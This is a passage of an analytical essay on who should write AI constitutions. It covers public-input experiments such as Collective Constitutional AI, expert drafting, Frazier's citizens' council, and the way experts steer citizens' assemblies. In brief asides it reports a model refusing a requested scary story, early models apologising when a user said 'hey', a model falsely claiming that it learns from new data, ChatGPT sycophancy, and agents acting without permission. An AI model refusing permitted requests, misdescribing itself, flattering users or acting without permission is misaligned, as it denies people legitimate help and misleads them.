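|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | Yes |
| 100% | 70% | 92.5% | 0.70 | No |
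| 95% | 40% | 81% | 0.38 | No |

The second statement is more popular than the first but fails because the smaller group likes it less. No statement could enter the constitution with less than 72.3% support in either group. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also gives the minority a veto, whose strength depends on how many groups the software finds. If support was equal across groups, a statement needed about 85% from each of the two groups, and would have needed about 90% from each of three with the same cutoff.

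The researchers based the cutoff on the length of Anthropic's existing constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that document, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted to avoid training problems and make the two documents comparable, and they acknowledge that they had no "true" threshold to aim for.

Participants agreed on most statements. The median score was 0.70. On a separate polarisation index, which runs from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split, the median was 0.25, equivalent to a vote of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passed. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because many statements were hard to oppose, such as those saying that an AI should be honest or kind.

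Most of the harder questions were left out of the constitution. One statement asked AI to put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and another asked it to put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the two groups, so the constitution takes no position on the conflict. Huang and colleagues also left the model to weigh the included principles against each other. For example, one principle favours answering questions "without filter", and another rejects advice on unlawful acts.

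### Where specialists shaped the result

Although no expert addressed the participants, researchers made decisions before, during and after the vote. They first wrote 21 "seed statements" to show participants what a useful statement looked like. Seven came from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. The two opposing statements about liberty and the common good were among the seeds.

Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made little difference, because participants soon added many more statements and only the first voters were especially likely to see the seeds. But at least nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the final constitution, some reworded or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's document. Anthropic's October 2023 account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, uses one of them, about human rights, as an example of how the public's principles resembled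 the company's. The participants voted for these statements, so they did agree with them, but they hadn't come up with them on their own.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicated, irrelevant or technically infeasible, and rewrote some others so that it could keep them. For instance, it rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was a factual judgement, but it also removed a question about values, because participants could not say whether an AI should report crimes if it were able to. An AI agent with access to email could do so today.

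The researchers then merged similar statements by hand, reducing ten about objectivity and bias to four. Three people worked independently and settled their differences by consensus. The researchers decided that repetition should not give any of the public's ideas extra weight, because participants might not have seen that someone else had already made the same point. Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, uses the word "harmless" six times. Anthropic was later unsure whether merging the duplicates was right, because keeping them might have better preserved majority opinion.

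Finally, they turned each statement into an instruction for comparing two possible responses. "AI should be respectful" simply became "Choose the response that is most respectful", but other statements changed more. Participants had asked that an AI always identify itself as an AI immediately, whereas the final principle favours whichever response "most identifies" itself as coming from an AI. A model trained on that principle might learn only that disclosure is better than concealment when it compares two answers, not that it has a duty to disclose in every conversation.

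These editors tried to stay close to the original wording, and they published their data and decisions. On most questions they probably had less influence than a persuasive witness would. But panel members can argue with a witness, while the participants here had no chance to approve or reject the edited constitution.

### The public's constitution and Anthropic's

The finished public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. The researchers estimated that about half of the concepts and values overlapped. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* shows the two side by side. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often describe behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

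| In the public's constitution, with no close match in Anthropic's | In Anthropic's constitution, with no close match in the public's |
|---|---|
| Give balanced information that reflects all sides | Say nothing objectionable to share with children |
| Be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities | Avoid giving the impression of medical authority |
| Be creative | |

The principle on disability is good evidence for asking the public, since Anthropic's staff had opposed discrimination in general but written nothing specific about accessibility. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a policy memo, argues that public input can reveal such blind spots. Other principles give a developer very little guidance, such as those that call for the "most worthwhile" or the "most acceptable" response.

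### The models trained on them

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution, using a method called Constitutional AI. The method requires a large set of prompts. For each prompt, a grading model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the main model learns to produce responses like the chosen one. The "Public" and "Standard" models were trained with the same data, settings and random seed, so any difference between them should come from the constitutions.

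The models were nearly identical in ability. The table gives their accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It also gives their Elo scores, which rank models by how often human raters prefer them.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
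| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Huang and colleagues describe the harmlessness gap as barely statistically significant, while Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference. The gap is small either way, since a 22-point Elo lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ benchmark tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes, partly by asking questions it doesn't have enough information to answer. The Public model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, with especially large reductions for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic still described the overall difference as small.

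On political questions, both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives. The Public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every political group than the other model was, probably because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion. Training a model on the public's rules could make it resemble the public less if people want an impartial chatbot more than one that shares their views.

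The Public model was more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence could settle. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the Standard model declined to take a view. But the Public model also refused to tell a scary story, apparently because one of the public's principles favours the response that is "least scary". The participant who wrote that principle may have been thinking of threats, or of AI in general, and probably didn't mean to rule out scary stories that users ask for.

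These results show that a public process can change a model without making it less capable. The researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution, so it is unclear whether the Public model follows the public's values better. The constitutions also differed in length and tone, so the public's values may not explain all of the reduction in bias. Anthropic later thought it was probably a mistake to use the same prompts for both models, because few of them may have been relevant to some of the public's principles.

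The training also depended heavily on specialists. Early versions of both models overemphasized harmlessness so much that they answered "hey" with an apology for previous harmful responses. Engineers fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness data. The research team doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the inventors of Constitutional AI, so a community that wants to train a model on its own constitution would probably need similar help.

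### Asking more people about AI agents

The Collective Intelligence Project has since asked people in many countries about AI through a series called Global Dialogues. The sixth round, on AI agents, had more than 1,000 participants. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if asking made them slower. Of those who used AI daily for work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake.

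These answers match complaints on Reddit about agents acting without permission, so it is less likely that the survey's wording produced them. But they leave a developer with a lot to decide. Someone who wants an agent to ask permission may be thinking of one question before a large payment, and might feel differently about forty questions while it plans a holiday. The Collective Intelligence Project passed its findings to a Stanford forum where members of the public deliberate about AI agents, so a survey without testimony can also help organisers decide what a later panel should discuss.

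*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether AI could represent people in policy discussions they have no time to attend. An AI agent interviewed each participant and then argued for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI wrote the resulting policy, which divided a budget among four priorities on a topic such as AI and privacy.

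The 746 participants, all from the US, tried this and two other processes. In one, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents playing other people. In the other, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy without any discussion. On a ten-point scale, they on average rated taking part directly 7.6, being represented by an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct participation on a longer satisfaction questionnaire, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

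Most participants thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt hers had been "steamrolled". But their satisfaction doesn't establish that the policy reflected everyone's views equally. To study that, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, and measured how closely the final budget matched the one each simulated person wanted. If a simulated person wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chose 25/25/25/25, 20% of the budget went somewhere she hadn't wanted it, so the match was 80 out of 100.

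Agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific amounts. They also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the other four models tested. None of these things makes a person's views more deserving of influence. Someone who knows how to instruct an agent could therefore get more than her share, and 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

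Simulated people are also a poor guide to how much the public disagrees. In an earlier experiment, agents wrote policies in ordinary language on behalf of simulated people, and they reached agreement as early as possible in every discussion. The researchers switched to budgets because not everyone can get what they want from a fixed sum.

Anthis and colleagues recommend agents partly for technical topics on which most people would need training. This would reintroduce expertise, because the agent would draw on information about the topic that the person it represents lacks. She could question a witness and then make up her own mind, but she may never find out why her agent changed its position after a technical argument.

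### When people are wrong about the facts

The main objection to asking people without testimony is that their answers may rest on mistakes. One of the public's principles in Collective Constitutional AI favours responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". This is a reasonable thing to want from a chatbot, but it seems to have led the Public model to misdescribe itself. When the researchers asked whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and claimed that it got smarter as it saw more data. The Standard model correctly answered that it did not learn from new experiences.

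A larger sample doesn't correct a false belief that most people share. With 1,000 people, the margin of error from random sampling is already only about 3 percentage points. If most people misunderstand how deleting conversations works, asking ten times as many will only measure that mistake more precisely.

First answers may also be unstable. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants gave their preferred budgets before and after each process. On average, they moved 15.4 percentage points of the budget after taking part directly and 13.9 after an agent represented them. Some of this may be noise, since the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without a process in between. If people's answers change that much by chance, a developer shouldn't treat any one of them as authoritative, and if the discussion caused the change, people hadn't considered something that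 mattered to them when they first answered.

Defenders of public input can reply that testimony makes answers unstable too, because a different witness might have swayed people differently. They can also restrict the public's role to questions that don't depend much on technical facts. For example, people need little briefing to say whether they want a human to fix an agent's mistakes. And if the public chooses a bad rule, continuing feedback of the kind Dai proposes gives people a chance to notice and object.

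That works well for harms that users can see. For example, they noticed within days that ChatGPT had become sycophantic. They would be much slower to notice that a chatbot was making them dependent, and might never find out that a company had leaked their data. People need to hear the evidence about such risks before their answers can express their values. Otherwise, someone who underestimates the risk of dependence may vote for a rule that she would reject by her own standards.

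One compromise is to let people write the first version of the rules without testimony and then have specialists point out factual problems. In Collective Constitutional AI, specialists could have told participants that the model did not learn from its conversations and asked whether they wanted it to admit its mistakes instead. The participants would still have set the agenda, and the specialists would have addressed only the facts behind proposals the participants had already made.

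## The case for letting experts write the rules and citizens choose among them

A company could also reverse the order, with specialists writing several complete sets of rules and citizens choosing among them, sending them back for revision or vetoing them. People can favour this division without thinking the public has bad values. Most people know what they want from a house but couldn't draw the plans for one, and the same may be true of a document used to train an AI model.

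### Why drafting takes skill

The public constitution of 2023 was a list of separate principles, so it could include statements that strangers had written independently. Anthropic has since moved to a document that explains how its values fit together. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that public input is harder to use with this approach because the principles need to be somewhat coherent, though he could still imagine gathering views from a wide variety of people.

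OpenAI regards "be honest" as a good value but an incomplete guide to what a model should do. It also wants its models to be warm, which conflicts with honesty when a user proudly shares a dull poem. Its Model Spec allows ordinary politeness in such cases but not white lies. A thousand people could vote for both honesty and warmth without noticing that someone still has to write a rule for when the two conflict.

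Drafters also need to know how models learn. Anthropic gives the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. Training a model to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the user might teach it the broader lesson that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Most jurors would probably see the rule as harmless.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) compares AI models to judges, who must also apply general language to cases its drafters didn't foresee. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on the two handicaps of people who write rules for the future: they don't know enough about what will happen, and they haven't settled what they would want in situations they haven't imagined. Experienced drafters have an advantage with the first handicap, but skill with language doesn't give anyone a better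 claim to decide what the rules should aim for.

Experts' skill is therefore a better reason to let them draft the rules than to let them decide what the rules should say. Parliaments employ lawyers to draft bills, but the lawyers take instructions about what the bills should do. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) proposes a division of labour for AI much like the one Christiano defends for democracies.

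Many choices become apparent only when someone starts writing the rules. OpenAI found that its staff could often agree once they had written down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. Citizens who gave their instructions and left before the drafting began would miss that stage.

### Whether anyone is an expert on values

Some philosophers make the bolder claim that training and study can make a person better at judging right and wrong. Peter Singer defended it in *Moral Experts* (1972), when leading philosophers tended to reject it. C. D. Broad, for example, had written that telling people what they ought to do was not part of a moral philosopher's professional business. In a later lecture, Singer (2024) described the change in moral philosophy since his student days as startling.

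Singer argues that moral expertise is possible. He starts from cases where values conflict, such as whether to tell a rich man that he has overpaid you or give the money to famine relief. Caring about doing right isn't enough to decide. You also need to gather information, work out which of it matters, combine it with your basic moral views, and guard against bias from your own interests. Someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time, should therefore reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone who lacks both.

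Much of this argument also supports citizens' panels. A panel gives lay people information and time, two of the three advantages Singer attributes to the expert. A philosopher who appears as a witness could give them some of the third, familiarity with moral arguments. Panel members may even be less biased, since a philosopher who works for an AI company has a financial interest in what its models are allowed to do.

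Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether philosophical training makes moral judgements more reliable. They treated professional philosophers as the best case for skilled moral reasoning, and gave the philosophers and two comparison groups the same hypothetical dilemmas in different orders. The order shifted all three groups' judgements by similar amounts and affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. A defender of Singer can answer that he described slow, well-informed work, which quick verdicts on puzzles don't test. That seems right, but the case for his kind of expertise then depends mostly on how plausible the argument sounds.

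David Archard, another philosopher, gave a different reason for doubt in 2011. He argued that philosophers can't claim special access to the foundations of morality, because modern moral theories are based on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. He thought this a better objection than the extent of philosophers' disagreement, which he considered a weak one. Even if philosophers are better at developing those precepts into a full set of judgements, Archard thought they shouldn't want other people to defer to them, because that would fit poorly with personal autonomy and democracy.

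The best reply is that people who start from the same moral principles may not be equally good at reasoning from them. Anyone can add, but mathematicians know things about numbers that other people don't. Common-sense principles also conflict, and someone who has studied those conflicts for years may see options that a panel would miss. This answers Archard's first argument but not his second, because an ethicist has no equivalent of a mathematical proof to show someone who doubts her advice.

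Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014), in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, think the debate has stalled because of how people understand expertise. Their account draws on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. If writing an AI's values takes this knowledge, the people who have it are probably those who have watched many models go wrong, and a philosophy degree won't be enough.

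### Who writes the rules now

At the leading developers, staff write the rules. Anthropic names Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads its work on Claude's character, as the main author of its constitution. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, wrote significant parts of many sections, and more than 30 colleagues commented. Several Claude models also gave feedback and in many cases wrote first drafts. Seventeen people outside the company gave detailed comments, including a bishop, a priest, several AI safety researchers and the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain.

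Anthropic expects to keep consulting experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields, and hopes an outside community will emerge to criticise documents like its constitution. Anyone can read the constitution and object to it, but the company describes no formal role for the public in writing or approving it.

Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the Model Spec. The company says it has made many changes in response to public criticism, feedback forms and exercises such as its 2025 survey. In that survey, participants agreed about 80% of the time with an AI model that ranked the same answers according to the existing Model Spec. OpenAI found that disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The result suggests that staff can write rules most people would accept on most questions.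 However, OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may have inflated the figure.

Google also relies on internal review. Google (2026) describes a forum within Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, that approves the release of new models.

Amodei distinguishes three "loops" for improving a constitution. In the first, a company revises its own. In the second, outsiders compare and criticise different companies' constitutions, which encourages each company to borrow the best parts. In the third, society more widely takes part. He wants a mix of all three, but the third has so far consisted of experiments. He wouldn't involve legislatures today because they are too slow.

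Even a published constitution may not apply to every model a company sells. Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access models and says that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, argues that the document therefore doesn't govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense.

### Whom Americans trust

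Surveys suggest that Americans trust independent experts more than companies or politicians. When Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, asked people whom they trusted to govern AI, 56% said independent experts, 50% technology companies and 35% the federal government. In a later Fathom survey of 2,036 people, independent experts and nonprofits ranked ahead of politicians and technology companies, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026).

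The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked respondents who should decide how AI develops. Their top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and AI companies came fourth.

Many people are suspicious of rules that companies write. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of adults said industry-drafted regulations are mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% said they are mainly designed to protect the public. Gallup found that 54% wanted the government to make rules for AI companies, 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set, and 16% would let each company make its own. 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release.

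Democrats have become more sceptical than Republicans of the federal government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). A scheme that relies on a federal agency for neutral expertise could therefore lose one party's trust after an election.

These surveys are fairly good evidence that people want experts to judge safety, but weaker evidence that they want experts to choose values. Someone may trust an engineer to test whether a model would help a terrorist, but not to decide how it should discuss abortion. The surveys also don't compare experts with a panel of citizens. Respondents may care as much about independence as about expertise, and the people who write the rules at Anthropic and OpenAI have the expertise but work for the companies.

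### Frazier's council, step by step

Frazier proposed his citizens' council in June 2026. He thinks the public's absence from decisions about AI constitutions is unsustainable, and that Congress is too slow and too widely distrusted to fill the gap. He also draws on Meta's experience. Meta once let users vote on some of its policies, but turnout was too low. It later created an Oversight Board of lawyers, former policymakers and civil society representatives, who have no direct connection to Meta's users.

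His plan gives a large role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main group of AI experts.

| Step | What would happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Random selection of 100 people from across the country, for two-year terms | Nobody, if the lottery is fair |
| Briefing | Experts in government and industry compile three months of training, probably with CAISI vetting it | Experts |
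| Pool | AI companies, a few research organisations, and petitions with at least 100,000 signatures supply constitutions | Mostly experts |
| Vetting | CAISI checks submissions for missing components and undue risks | Experts |
| Selection | The council chooses three constitutions | Citizens |
| Adoption | Companies that want certain federal contracts train their models on one of the three | Companies |
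| Revision | CAISI can recall the council and suggest amendments, and the next council can keep, amend or replace the constitutions | Citizens, often prompted by experts |

Three months of training should make the council's members far better informed than an ordinary citizens' jury. But some of their trainers might work for companies whose constitutions are in the competition. An engineer from OpenAI who explains why a model needs hard rules and overridable defaults could make OpenAI's approach seem like the normal one, even if she is trying to be fair. The council would then face the same risk as a jury whose organisers chose its witnesses badly.

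Frazier says CAISI would analyse the constitutions without selecting any. But to ensure that no submission lacks "key components" or poses "undue risks", the agency would have to decide what those terms mean. Frazier doesn't say whether it could exclude a submission that fails, which would give it a veto, or only publish a warning, which the council could ignore. The agency is also part of a government with its own views. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, describe an expansive federal effort to dictate AI models' values, partly through purchasing rules.

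The citizens have real power when they choose the three constitutions. According to Lawfare, lay people as well as experts can read these documents. A reader can't easily predict how a model trained on one will behave, but CAISI would evaluate models trained under each constitution. Council members could then compare the models' behavior as well as the texts, which would be considerably better than voting on the texts alone.

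Companies that gave up the contracts could still train their models on anything they liked. That freedom matters legally. McMullan and Frazier warn that regulating a constitution's contents directly runs into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Frazier expects few companies to refuse such lucrative contracts, and thinks other large customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

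The two-year cycle may be too slow for technical details. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify, among other things, how models should interact with teenagers and respond to false premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). It is unclear whether Frazier's plan would let a company make such a change without going back to the council. If it did, the company's staff would regain some of the power the council was meant to take from them.

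### How the pool limits the choice

Imagine that the constitutions differ only in how often an AI agent must stop to ask permission, from 0 (never) to 10 (before every step). The median member of the council wants a 7, so at least half the members want 7 or more. The companies submit constitutions at 2, 3 and 4, and a university submits one at 5. If the council decides by majority, it will choose 5, 4 and 3. A company that wants as few interruptions as possible will then adopt the 3. The result is four points below what the median member wanted, even though every member voted freely.

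A petition could add a constitution at 7. The council would then choose 7, 5 and 4, and the same company would adopt the 4. The wider pool would move the outcome by only one point, because the company would still make the final choice among the three approved constitutions. If the council approved only one, the company would have to accept the 7 or lose the contracts. Frazier's reason for including petitions is sound, but someone has to write a complete constitution before anyone can sign a petition for it, and an advocacy group could do that much more easily than a few worried parents.

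Real constitutions cover many questions, so members would have even less control over each one. A member might prefer one company's rules on privacy and another's on politics but have no way to combine them. And if all the drafters agreed that chatbots may act as romantic partners, a council that unanimously disagreed could not express this by choosing among the drafts.

A right to reject the whole pool, which Frazier's outline doesn't include, would help if rejection hurt the companies. Suppose the company's current rule is a 2 and stays in force after a veto. Most members would then accept a 3, since it is closer to what they want. If a veto suspended the contracts instead, the drafters would have a strong reason to move towards 7. Another solution is to let the first council amend the constitutions, as later councils could. It would then need drafters who worked for it, or it might produce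 the kind of incoherent document that made people want expert authors.

A month after proposing the council, Frazier published a different plan with Reddie in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (2026). Under this plan, randomly selected panels would judge hypothetical cases, such as a legal dispute or a decision about going to war, and explain their reasons. AI models would receive the same cases and materials, and the government would favour models whose conclusions and reasoning came closest to the panels'.

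The citizens in this plan would no longer depend on a pool of finished constitutions. Their judgements would be the standard for the models, and the expert committees could not overrule them. But a model could score well by sharing the public's mistakes, and on issues such as abortion there may be no single public view to match. The committees would also write the cases, select the facts and set out the competing arguments. Frazier and Reddie concede that in the most specialised fields, a lay panel will follow whichever expert framing is most persuasive, so a model's score would partly measure its agreement with the committee.

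## The case that experts and organisers steer the result, and the safeguards against it

Frazier and Reddie worry that a lay panel will follow the most persuasive expert. Critics of minipublics argue more broadly that people without a vote on the panel make many of the decisions that matter. Participants may vote freely at the end and still reach the verdict the organisers would have reached without them.

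The table lists eight ways this could happen, along with the trace each would leave and the main safeguard against it.

| Route | How it works | Possible trace | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | The agenda rules out some answers | Members keep raising a subject that has no session | Members can change the agenda |
| Choice of witnesses | Organisers invite, or can only find, people who lean one way | Members' requests for other witnesses go nowhere | Members choose some witnesses |
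| Wording of the briefing | Disputed estimates appear as settled facts | Only one side objects to the text | Opponents review it beforehand |
| Framing | Witnesses treat a question of values as a technical one | Recommendations repeat the witnesses' categories | Witnesses come from different fields or have direct experience |
| Deference to credentials | Members follow the most eminent speaker | Members ask for advice and rarely challenge it | Members talk in small groups before they ask questions |
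| Time pressure | Members hear few witnesses and vote on things they have barely discussed | Long packages pass almost unanimously | A narrower question and separate votes |
| Help with drafting | Experts add, drop or reword proposals | The final text differs from members' own notes | Organisers keep every draft, and members approve the wording |
| Sponsor with a stake | Whoever pays influences all of the above | Mistakes mostly favour the sponsor | An independent oversight board |

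None of these traces proves capture. Members may repeat a witness's proposal because it is a good one.

### Setting the question

In 2019 and 2020, 150 randomly chosen citizens spent nine months working out how France could fairly cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) were among 30 social scientists who watched the sessions of this Citizens' Convention for Climate and surveyed its members. Their paper, *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, reports the observations on which they most agreed.

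A governance committee set the agenda and divided the members into groups on housing, work, transport, food and consumption. These subjects mostly concern demand for energy, so the convention largely ignored how France should produce it, including the role of nuclear power.

The members did change the agenda, though. The committee had planned to discuss the carbon tax, which had helped set off the Yellow Vest protests a year earlier. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising it. In the second, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion with economists, saying they weren't there to make up for the government's failures on the tax. The convention never returned to the subject. By the final session, 57% of those voting wanted a five-year moratorium on discussing an increase.

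Giraudet and colleagues treat this as evidence of the members' independence, and it counts against the idea that the organisers controlled everything. But it also shows that participants can capture an agenda, because a few members had closed a question in the middle of the testimony on it, when about half the convention still favoured an increase.

An AI company that asks a panel how its companion chatbot should protect lonely users has already assumed that it will sell one. A broader question can cause problems too. In 2025 a Dutch assembly of 175 people considered how the country could eat, travel and use goods in ways that are better for the climate. The Dutch interior ministry's *Reflectie op instrument burgerberaad* (2026) summarises an independent evaluation, which found that the question was too broad in practice and that this made it harder to involve experts. A panel that covers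 more subjects can hear fewer witnesses on each, so each choice of witness matters more.

### Finding the witnesses

Organisers often have to take whichever witnesses will come, although critics tend to imagine them picking the ones they want. In *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020) studied three citizens' juries on onshore wind farms, held in Scottish towns in 2013 and 2014 with 47 jurors in total. They interviewed all seven witnesses about six months later and five of them again the following year. They also compared the juries with nine other projects on energy and the environment.

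Each jury heard one neutral witness, two who favoured wind farms and two who opposed them. The organisers approached 25 people to find seven witnesses, and one of the seven was a member of the project's own stewarding board, whom they used because they could find nobody else. Most of those who declined cited other commitments, often family or caring responsibilities. The organisers invited several women, but none could attend. A Canadian project on electricity had to approach 34 people to find seven witnesses.

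The witnesses received only their expenses. All three who spoke for wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body, so they could probably count testifying as part of their jobs. An academic or a volunteer would have had to give up several Saturdays. Organisers can therefore end up with a skewed set of witnesses even if they favour neither side.

Paying witnesses might help, but five of the seven thought payment inappropriate or unnecessary, and one said it would compromise a witness's position. That worry seems misplaced if the alternative is a witness paid by their employer.

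A published list of the Scottish witnesses would have named seven people and left out the 18 who did not testify. Organisers could more usefully publish whom they approached, who suggested each person, and why some did not appear.

Roberts, Salamon and colleagues examined public reports on 23 British citizens' assemblies, panels and juries on climate change for *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (2022). No report gave the witnesses' demographic characteristics or explained in detail how organisers had chosen the witnesses or the people overseeing them. Roberts adds in *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion* that this was so even when there were as many experts as citizens.

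These findings are about reporting, so they don't establish that the witnesses were unrepresentative. The researchers recommend demographic targets for witnesses. For a panel on AI, these would solve only part of the problem, because witnesses of different ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds could all work for AI companies.

### Informing, teaching and advocating

The organisers of the Scottish juries asked the neutral witness to explain the wider context "rather as a teacher might", and the other witnesses to present evidence and arguments for their own positions. In practice the roles overlapped. At least three witnesses thought their job was to educate the jurors, and four doubted that the jurors could learn much in the time. Jurors and other witnesses questioned whether the neutral witness was neutral, and one witness complained that there was "nobody to cross-examine him".

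A neutral introduction has more influence than it seems to, because members hear it when they know least and aren't expecting advocacy. On a panel about companion chatbots, emotional dependence may seem like a side issue if an engineer first explains how language models work, while the chatbot's benefits may seem secondary if a psychologist first describes a dependent user. Organisers could have two people who disagree write the introduction together, or let the advocates question the neutral witness.

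The witnesses all considered their own evidence sound and doubted their opponents'. Three said the organisers should have screened the evidence beforehand. The organisers had asked for slides in advance, but nobody sent any. Screening would also let whoever did it remove inconvenient evidence. Roberts and colleagues suggest recording or live-streaming testimony instead, so that outsiders can challenge it. This would work better for a long assembly than for a jury that votes two weeks later, perhaps before anyone has noticed a mistake.

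All the witnesses disliked the debate format, and most thought it too simple because the issue had more than two sides. A debate over whether to allow or ban companion chatbots would leave little room to discuss a time limit or a minimum age.

The stewarding board chose not to include people who had lived near a wind farm development as witnesses. At least half the witnesses thought such testimony would have helped, while others considered ordinary residents unqualified. One witness said he would send someone who had recently known nothing about community energy to convince people of its merits, rather than an expert in a suit.

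The Scottish jurors did not simply defer to the witnesses, several of whom found the questioning tougher than they had expected. The jurors mostly tried to fill gaps in their knowledge rather than react to the speakers' emotions. In the second session, which no witnesses attended, two organisers answered factual questions and sometimes challenged jurors who agreed too readily. Roberts and colleagues think this helped but acknowledge that it gave the organisers a good deal of potential influence.

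### Asking for policies or asking for values

The Irish Citizens' Assembly spent two weekends in 2017 on how the state could make Ireland a leader in tackling climate change. Its 99 members heard 15 witnesses, who together proposed about 60 policies. Members could suggest their own, but all 13 of the assembly's recommendations reflected proposals from the experts. Policies that one witness pushed hard, or that several witnesses mentioned, were more likely to be recommended.

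The setting probably encouraged members to defer to the witnesses. The chair introduced the witnesses by their distinguished positions, and they spoke from a podium to members seated at round tables. Members mostly asked for clarification, and one recalled asking the experts to "tell us what to advise". A separate group of expert advisers was supposed to give only technical help with the ballot, but one of them said the group had raised most of the recommendations on it.

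The experts clearly had a lot of influence, but this does not prove capture. The members made a real choice in picking 13 policies out of 60, and the witnesses may have left them few sensible policies to add. The members also backed a tax on farm emissions, which the prime minister immediately rejected, so they were not simply approving what the government wanted.

A Dutch exercise in 2021 used a different method, participatory value evaluation. On a website, 10,810 people used sliders to show how much effort the government should put into each of ten climate policies, such as a meat tax and more offshore wind. The site showed them how close their choices came to a 55% cut in emissions. They then explained their reasons in writing.

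These participants had much less choice of policy than the Irish members. Researchers and policymakers had picked the ten options, and the website presented the experts' estimates as facts, with no experts there to question. But the participants' written reasons revealed four conditions for supporting ambitious climate policy that Dutch policymakers had not been fully aware of: the government should act visibly against large polluters, protect people on low incomes, make polluters pay, and ensure that the benefits outweighed the costs.

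Experts still have influence when citizens are asked for their values, because researchers had to reduce thousands of comments to four conditions. But citizens are being asked about something they know more about. Goda Perlaviciute, who served on the scientific board of the 2025 Dutch assembly, has proposed treating citizens as experts on their own values, according to EP Groningen's *Values rise to the top in Dutch national climate citizens assembly*.

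Letting citizens set their priorities before experts join can also help. *Democratising science?* describes a Dutch process in which citizens first drew on their own experience to choose the themes that mattered most to them. Climate researchers and policymakers then joined their small groups as participants, without giving presentations. A panel on companion chatbots could first decide that a chatbot must never make it harder for a user to leave, and then ask engineers which designs would achieve this.

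Seating experts at the tables makes them less imposing, but each table then hears something different, and nobody outside the table can correct an expert's mistake. A confident scientist may also sway six people more easily than a hundred.

### Experts who help with the writing

President Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", and in return he wanted them ready to implement. The members needed a lot of help to achieve this, so between sessions 19 technical advisers assessed their ideas and six legal advisers turned them into legal language.

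Giraudet and colleagues saw experts push for some measures and discard others. Facilitators stepped in to protect the members' views, but not always. The measures on buildings and European farm policy strongly reflected the experts' opinions, but those on speed limits and the food industry were quite different from what most experts had suggested.

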